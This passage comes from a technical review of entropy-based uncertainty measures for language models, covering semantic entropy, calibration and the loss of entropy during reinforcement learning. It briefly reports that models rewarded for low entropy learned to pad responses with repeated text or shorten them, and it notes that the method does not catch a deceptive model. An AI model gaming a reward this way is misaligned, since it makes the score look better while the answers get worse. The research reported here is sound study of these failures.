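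Some grouping errors have no general fix, because the right level of detail depends on the question. Farquhar and colleagues agree that grouping takes judgement about context, and give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two sampled answers were 1 October 1998 and one was just 1998. GPT-3.5 put the full date and the year in separate groups, so the method flagged a right answer as a probable confabulation.

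Another problem is that a looser rule can make the entropy depend on the order of the answers. For short answers about biographies, the same researchers group two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. To save time, they compare each new answer only with the first member of each group. Suppose the samples are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "2 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates join its group and the entropy is 0. If "1998" comes last, the two dates are already in separate groups, so it joins one of them and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

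### How many samples

A small sample can miss an answer. If a model gives Florence a probability of 90% and Rome 10%, all ten samples will be Florence about 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy will be 0. With five samples, this happens 59% of the time. Knowing the probabilities of the sampled answers doesn't help, because the method divides each group's probability by the total for the groups it found, so a single group always gets 1. In this example, estimating entropy from the counts in ten samples gives 0.38 bits on average, while the true value is 0.47.

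Several papers try to estimate uncertainty better from the same number of samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model can produce, including those that didn't appear in the samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics, which raised the AUROC on Google searches from 0.744 to 0.760 in one test with seven samples per question. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) steers the model toward answers with new meanings, so that fewer samples repeat the same meaning.

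Sampling also takes time and money. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata object that a commercial service would have to pay for several long prompts per question and keep its users waiting. Kuhn and colleagues argue that fewer than 20 samples are often enough, and that grouping adds little time or expense because the entailment model is small and compares each new answer with only one member of every group. The point about grouping is weaker for the main experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, which used GPT-3.5 to group answers. Even with a small entailment model, Hoche and colleagues found that grouping 20 answers took 1.18 seconds per question, on top of the time needed to generate them, while their encoder took 0.03 seconds.

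In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes, simple classifiers that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal states. Training a probe requires sampled answers but no answer key, and the trained probe needs no sampling. *LProp* (2026), which uses the probe as a baseline, points out that its target is semantic entropy, not whether the answer is wrong. Even a perfect probe would therefore miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

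Counting samples is the usual solution when a model's provider doesn't publish token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues developed the discrete version because GPT-4's probabilities weren't available when they ran their experiments.

### Long answers and reasoning

Two versions of a paragraph almost never mean exactly the same thing. If a model writes ten biographies of one person, each will probably form its own group, and the entropy will be at its maximum of 3.32 bits whether or not the facts agree. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a text into single claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For every claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Each claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its six questions.

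This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true. But it takes 18 extra answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims. Farquhar and colleagues say that poorly targeted questions caused most of its errors. The test was also small, with only 45 false claims.

Uncertainty scores are less reliable when they cover a whole long answer. In one task used by Agnimo and colleagues, people marked statements in summaries and other texts that the source document didn't support. The texts averaged about 194 tokens. For the larger Llama 2 model, the number of tokens predicted which texts had an unsupported statement with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty scores. The share of texts with such a statement rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Some increase is expected, because one unsupported statement makes the whole text count as an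 error. If each sentence had a 5% chance of being unsupported, 23% of five-sentence texts and 64% of twenty-sentence texts would contain an error. Among texts of similar length, the probability of the whole answer performed near or below chance for both Llama models, but it remained useful for Mistral.

When a model reasons before answering, the entropy measured after one chain of reasoning can miss disagreement between attempts. Suppose a model concludes Florence in half of its attempts at a question and Rome in the other half, and each time gives its conclusion a probability of 99%. The entropy of the final answer, measured after the reasoning, is only 0.08 bits in each attempt, but it is 1 bit across attempts. To detect the disagreement, a researcher has to sample the reasoning anew each time and group only the final answers, so ten samples take much more computation than ten short sentences.

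There is little evidence on recent models. *The Illusion of Progress*, Agnimo and colleagues, and Hoche and colleagues all tested models with at most 13 billion parameters. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) includes semantic entropy results for GPT-5.2, with ten samples per question. For two smaller models, it also compares semantic entropy with the probability of the answer, with and without written reasoning. It concludes that no type of score is best both for ranking answers and for estimating how likely they are to be right.

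### Errors repeated in every sample

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is 0, so the measure misses the error. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't address errors learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning or attempts to mislead the user. They think these problems have different causes and need separate remedies. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't protect against a model capable of deception.

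Farquhar and colleagues also use this limitation to defend their results. They counted every wrong answer as an error, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy can't detect, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. The argument is partly circular. Confabulations are by definition answers that vary between samples, so testing only on them would keep the errors with high semantic entropy and drop those with low entropy. The score would rise even if the method were no more useful to someone who wants to avoid all wrong answers. Their stronger argument is that semantic entropy did better than the classifier, which could in principle learn to spot consistent errors too. They take this as a sign that a large share of the tested models' mistakes were arbitrary.

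Rephrasing the question, instead of only changing the random seed, might expose more errors. Another possibility is to sample from several models, since *CoE* (2026) notes that each may be sure of a different answer.

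## Calibration, and how later training changes entropy

A fully calibrated model's average entropy equals its expected log loss, so low average entropy indicates good predictions. Real models are only roughly calibrated. Pretraining tends to bring them close to calibration on familiar text, but later training often makes them less calibrated.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe two common tools. A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the top answer, and plots the share of right answers in each bin. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

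ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then answers 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right. The accuracies are 75% and 55%, so the gaps are 15 and 5 points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

ECE measures calibration only for the answer the model rates most probable, so a model with an ECE of 0 can still have an entropy that differs from its log loss.

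Guo and colleagues found that newer image-recognition networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On a 100-class image dataset, a small network of an older design had an ECE of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss rose.

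### What temperature scaling does to entropy

Their remedy, temperature scaling, sets the softmax temperature T to the value that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of examples with known answers. This changes the entropy but not the ranking of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Suppose a model always gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, but the more probable answer is right only 70% of the time. Its entropy is 0.47 bits and its average log loss is 1.10 bits. A temperature of 2.59 minimizes the log loss by changing the probabilities to 70% and 30%. Entropy then rises to 0.88 bits, and log loss falls to the same value.

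The two always meet at the best temperature, even if the model is still not fully calibrated. Writing β for 1/T, the log loss in nats for a right answer y is

ln Σ exp(βz(y′)) − βz(y)

The slope of the log loss with respect to β is the average score under the model's probabilities minus the score of the right answer. At the best temperature, this slope averages 0 over the examples, so replacing each right answer's score with the model's average score doesn't change the mean log loss. This replacement turns the log loss formula into the entropy formula, so the mean log loss equals the mean entropy.

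This equality holds only on average over the examples used to choose T. Some prompts may still have far too little entropy and others too much. Choosing T also requires an answer key, and anyone who has one can compare the accuracy of two templates directly.

### BERT and RoBERTa as classifiers

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) measured the ECE of BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a story. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned the models on one dataset for each task, then tested them on that dataset and on a less familiar one.

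| Test data | BERT | BERT, rescaled | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 2.54% | 1.14% | 1.93% | 0.84% |
| QQP (familiar) | 2.71% | 0.97% | 2.33% | 0.88% |
| SWAG (familiar) | 2.49% | 0.85% | 1.76% | 0.76% |
| MNLI (unfamiliar) | 7.03% | 3.61% | 3.62% | 1.46% |
| TwitterPPDB (unfamiliar) | 8.51% | 7.15% | 9.55% | 7.86% |
| HellaSWAG (unfamiliar) | 12.62% | 12.83% | 11.93% | 11.22% |

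Both models were well calibrated on familiar data, and a temperature chosen on that data improved their calibration further. It helped much less on two of the unfamiliar datasets, which needed temperatures of about 2.8 to 3.6 instead of 1.0 to 1.4. For BERT on pairs of tweets, the best temperature was 2.91, which lowers a confidence of 90% to 68% and raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.90 bits.

Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains a model to give the right label a probability of 90% instead of 100%. This raises entropy on all inputs. It lowered BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG from 12.62% to 5.73% but raised it on SNLI from 2.54% to 7.12%.

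These results are for classifiers fine-tuned to choose among two to four options, not for models filling in a blank. Pretraining encourages well-calibrated probabilities when BERT predicts hidden words in ordinary text. But a short template with an obscure name may differ from BERT's pretraining text as much as the tweets differed from the classifiers' training data, so the low ECEs in the first three rows are no reason to trust BERT's entropy on cloze prompts.

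### Why rewards for right answers sharpen a model

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests with good replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from a program that checks whether the answer is right.

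A reward for right answers favours different probabilities than log loss does. Suppose that, given the information a model has, the right answer is France with a probability of 60% and Texas with a probability of 40%. Log loss is lowest if the model gives them exactly those probabilities. A model that samples its answers this way is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while one that always answers France is right 60% of the time. Rewarding only correctness therefore pushes entropy toward zero, even when the model's information leaves the answer uncertain. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) similarly argues that such rewards encourage a model to guess when it is uncertain.

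In the reliability diagrams in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was visibly worse after further training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked this change during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B became more accurate, but its calibration got worse. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so it was almost equally confident in all its answers.

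Instruction-tuned models also tend to have lower entropy than the pretrained models they come from. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average entropy of 0.812 per token for a pretrained model and 0.377 for its instruction-tuned version.

### How entropy falls during reinforcement learning

Studies of reinforcement learning usually measure token entropy, the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over a whole response, including the reasoning. It can differ a lot from answer entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found high entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however". A model may vary in its choice of these words and still reach the same answer every time.

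Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, report that token entropy drops sharply early in training unless researchers intervene. In runs with eleven models from four families, Cui and colleagues found that after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. They fitted performance R to entropy H with the formula

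R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, and reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy is 0. They conclude that a model pays for its gains with entropy and stops improving when it runs out.

Their explanation starts from the scores that go into the softmax. For a small step of training,

change in entropy ≈ −covariance(log probability of a token, change in its score)

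Entropy therefore falls when training raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. If a model gives A 70% and B 30%, its entropy is 0.88 bits. Raising A's score by 1 lowers the entropy to 0.57 bits, while raising B's score by 1 increases it to almost 1 bit. In the experiments, the covariance was positive for most of training because the likely tokens were mostly the ones that received rewards.

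Cui and colleagues slow the fall in entropy by restricting updates on tokens with a high covariance. verl's *Recipe*, a page of documentation for a training library, compares their two methods with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The better method raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 45.8 with GRPO to 52.2, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 21.8 to 36.8. The average gain for the 7-billion-parameter model was only 2.0 points.

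A model can, however, improve without losing entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* describes a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B that added a reward for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Entropy stayed around that level, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run. The formula from Cui and colleagues therefore describes only training without such control.

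The same study compared token entropy with average accuracy during training. The rank correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, 0.05 to 0.42 on three mathematics benchmarks and slightly negative on two others. On an instruction-following test it was 0.63, so the model tended to do better when its entropy was higher. A fall in token entropy is therefore poor evidence that a model has improved.

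### Predicting errors on multiple-choice questions

Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, tested how well entropy predicts errors on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions, most with ten options. They computed entropy over the whole vocabulary at the one or two tokens that give the chosen option's number. They used a larger language model to rate how much reasoning each question required. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

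| Questions | Qwen 72B | Qwen 1.5B | Phi-4 | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Little reasoning required | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Much reasoning required | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Biology | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Economics | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Psychology | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Physics | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
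| Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Law | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| History | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors in subjects that depend on knowledge but not in those that depend on reasoning. The evidence for this is mixed. All four models did worse on questions that required a lot of reasoning, but the difference was only 0.05 to 0.10. For Qwen 72B, entropy still worked fairly well in mathematics, and its two weakest subjects were history and law, which should depend heavily on knowledge.

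How well entropy predicted errors depended more on the model than on the subject. Entropy worked better for the larger Qwen than for the smaller one, but even for the smaller one it worked much better than for Phi-4 and Mistral, which have many times more parameters. Part of the reason may be that entropy over the whole vocabulary also counts probability on tokens that aren't options. The paper calls the Mistral model instruction-tuned in one place and pretrained in another, so its low scores are weak evidence about the effect of later training.

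Sychev and colleagues report that all the models were overconfident when their entropy was low. However, they calculate confidence by normalising entropy and inverting it, which doesn't give the probability of being right. A score of this kind can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. For example, a calibrated model that splits its probability evenly between two of ten options is right half the time, but one minus its normalised entropy is 1 − 1/log₂ 10, or about 0.70.

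Being well calibrated is also different from predicting errors well. A model that is always 20 points too confident is badly calibrated, but its confidence may still rank right answers above wrong ones. By the researchers' own measure, Qwen 1.5B was the best calibrated of the four models, but entropy predicted errors better for Qwen 72B. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) found a similar result using the highest probability instead of entropy.

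### Entropy as a training target

If low entropy goes with right answers, deliberately lowering entropy might make a model more accurate. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this in three ways, none of which uses right answers in the objective. The first fine-tunes a model to lower its token entropy on its own responses. The second uses reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward. The third leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the scores of each token as it writes.

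They compared the two training methods with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, run on 60,000 prompts with checkable answers. The table shows average accuracy on five math tests and two coding tests.

| Training | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | Coding, Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning for low entropy | 40.2% | 22.8% | 20.5% |
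| Reward for low token entropy | 42.9% | 27.0% | 19.9% |
| RLOO with checked answers | 43.9% | 27.5% | 25.6% |

For Qwen, lowering entropy worked almost as well as rewarding right answers. For Llama, it hardly helped, although rewarding right answers did. Lowering entropy also failed on a test of predicting people's values from their other statements, where accuracy went from 65.9% to at most 66.3%. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the method needs a capable model whose confidence correlates with correctness.

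The third method's most striking result was on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. On the full problems, the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 4.6% to 10.7%, higher than GPT-4o's 9.2%. However, each problem is worth about 1.5 points, so the model solved only about four more problems.

Other researchers have trained models to minimise semantic entropy. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that doing this on questions without reference answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%.

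### How sharpening can raise accuracy

A method that lowers entropy only by strengthening the model's existing preference can't correct a wrong top answer at a single blank. It can help a model that reasons in many steps and samples its words, because different attempts then reach different answers.

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer in 60% of attempts and each of two wrong answers in 20%. On the other 30, it gives the right answer in 20% of attempts, one wrong answer in 45% and another in 35%. Its expected accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, even though the training added no information about any question.

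*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process for a reward that goes to whichever answer is most common. If the model fully adapted to the reward in each round, the odds of that answer would grow by the same factor every time. With a factor of 3, a right answer at 60% would go to 82% and then 93%, and a wrong answer at 45% would go to 71% and then 88%. The researchers argue that all rewards based on a model's own certainty, or on agreement among its answers, have this sharpening effect.

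They also trained a small Qwen3 model to lower its entropy on one problem at a time. In 22 of 25 cases, this only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. But when they trained the model on six problems where its most confident attempts were mostly wrong, it began to solve two problems outside that set that it had previously got wrong.

### Disputes about the gains

Much of the early gain may come from neater formatting. Graders usually look for the final answer in a marked box, so a model that rambles or leaves out the box gets no credit. Zhang and colleagues assessed format and correctness separately when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own certainty. The table shows how many of about 500 mathematics problems fell into each group.

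| Training steps | Right, in the right format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

Counting only answers in the right format, the model improved by 28 problems in the first 20 steps. Counting all right answers, it didn't improve at all, and then it got worse. (The paper's text gives 235 right answers at step 40, but its detailed counts add up to 261, so it seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong.)

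*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports that some of its largest gains came from models that started near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. But it found strong improvements in models that already followed instructions well, whereas Zhang and colleagues found little or no improvement in instruction-tuned models.

Raising entropy can also improve accuracy. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem with higher entropy as the only goal. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 39.8% to 63.8% after 60 steps. Greater certainty can't explain that gain. Perhaps almost any brief training corrects flaws in how this model answers by default, which would also explain some of the success of entropy minimisation.

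Another possible explanation for the gains is that Qwen models had seen the test problems in pretraining. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* tests this with a 7-billion-parameter model that its authors pretrained from scratch on data without test problems. The model still improved in mathematics, logic and coding after about ten steps of entropy minimisation on one unlabelled example. Leaked problems therefore don't fully explain the gains, though better formatting remains a possible explanation.

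Longer training usually destroys the gains. He et al. compared five rewards based on a model's own certainty or agreement. Accuracy rose at first and later fell, and even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. This decline matters for the results of Agarwal et al., who used a validation set to decide when to stop reinforcement learning early. If they measured accuracy on that set, they needed some correct answers after all.

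Higher starting entropy seems to bring larger gains and a risk of more severe collapse. Zhang and colleagues mixed the weights of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with a starting entropy of 0.489 or above improved clearly, while those at 0.436 or below barely improved. But *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that collapse became more severe with higher starting entropy and with more training problems.

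### Whether minimised entropy still measures uncertainty

In the example with 100 questions, entropy is a good warning sign before training. It is 1.37 bits on the questions where the most common answer is right and 1.51 bits on the others. After two rounds of sharpening by a factor of 3, the values are 0.43 and 0.64 bits. The model is now far too confident on the second group, but that group still has higher entropy, so a higher temperature could still correct much of the overconfidence. If training continues until every answer is certain, accuracy rises from the original 48% to 70%, but all the entropies are 0. Entropy can then no longer help to find the 30 wrong answers, and no temperature can restore the difference between the groups.

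*Revisiting Entropy* has the most direct evidence on real models. After ordinary GRPO training, the model gave higher probabilities to both its right and wrong responses, and the gap between the two narrowed. Adding a small reward for low entropy strengthened both effects, while rewarding high entropy weakened them. The researchers interpret the narrower gap as a loss of the ability to tell right from wrong, but sharpening compresses the gap even when it leaves the order of the responses unchanged, as in the example. Measuring AUROC before and after training would show whether the model lost that ability.

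Training can also lower entropy without improving the answers. He et al. found that models rewarded for low average entropy per token learned to pad their responses with repeated text, which is easy to predict. A model rewarded for the probability of its whole response learned to write very short ones. In both cases, the answers got worse even though the uncertainty score improved.

One way around the problem is to train a separate measure of confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes a method in which a model states a probability along with its answer, and the reward depends on whether the answer is right and how well the stated probability fits the outcome. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also trains confidence along with accuracy, on the grounds that the probability of a text is not the probability that it is correct. A model trained either way could answer "France" every time,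 giving an answer entropy of 0, and still report 60% confidence in that answer.
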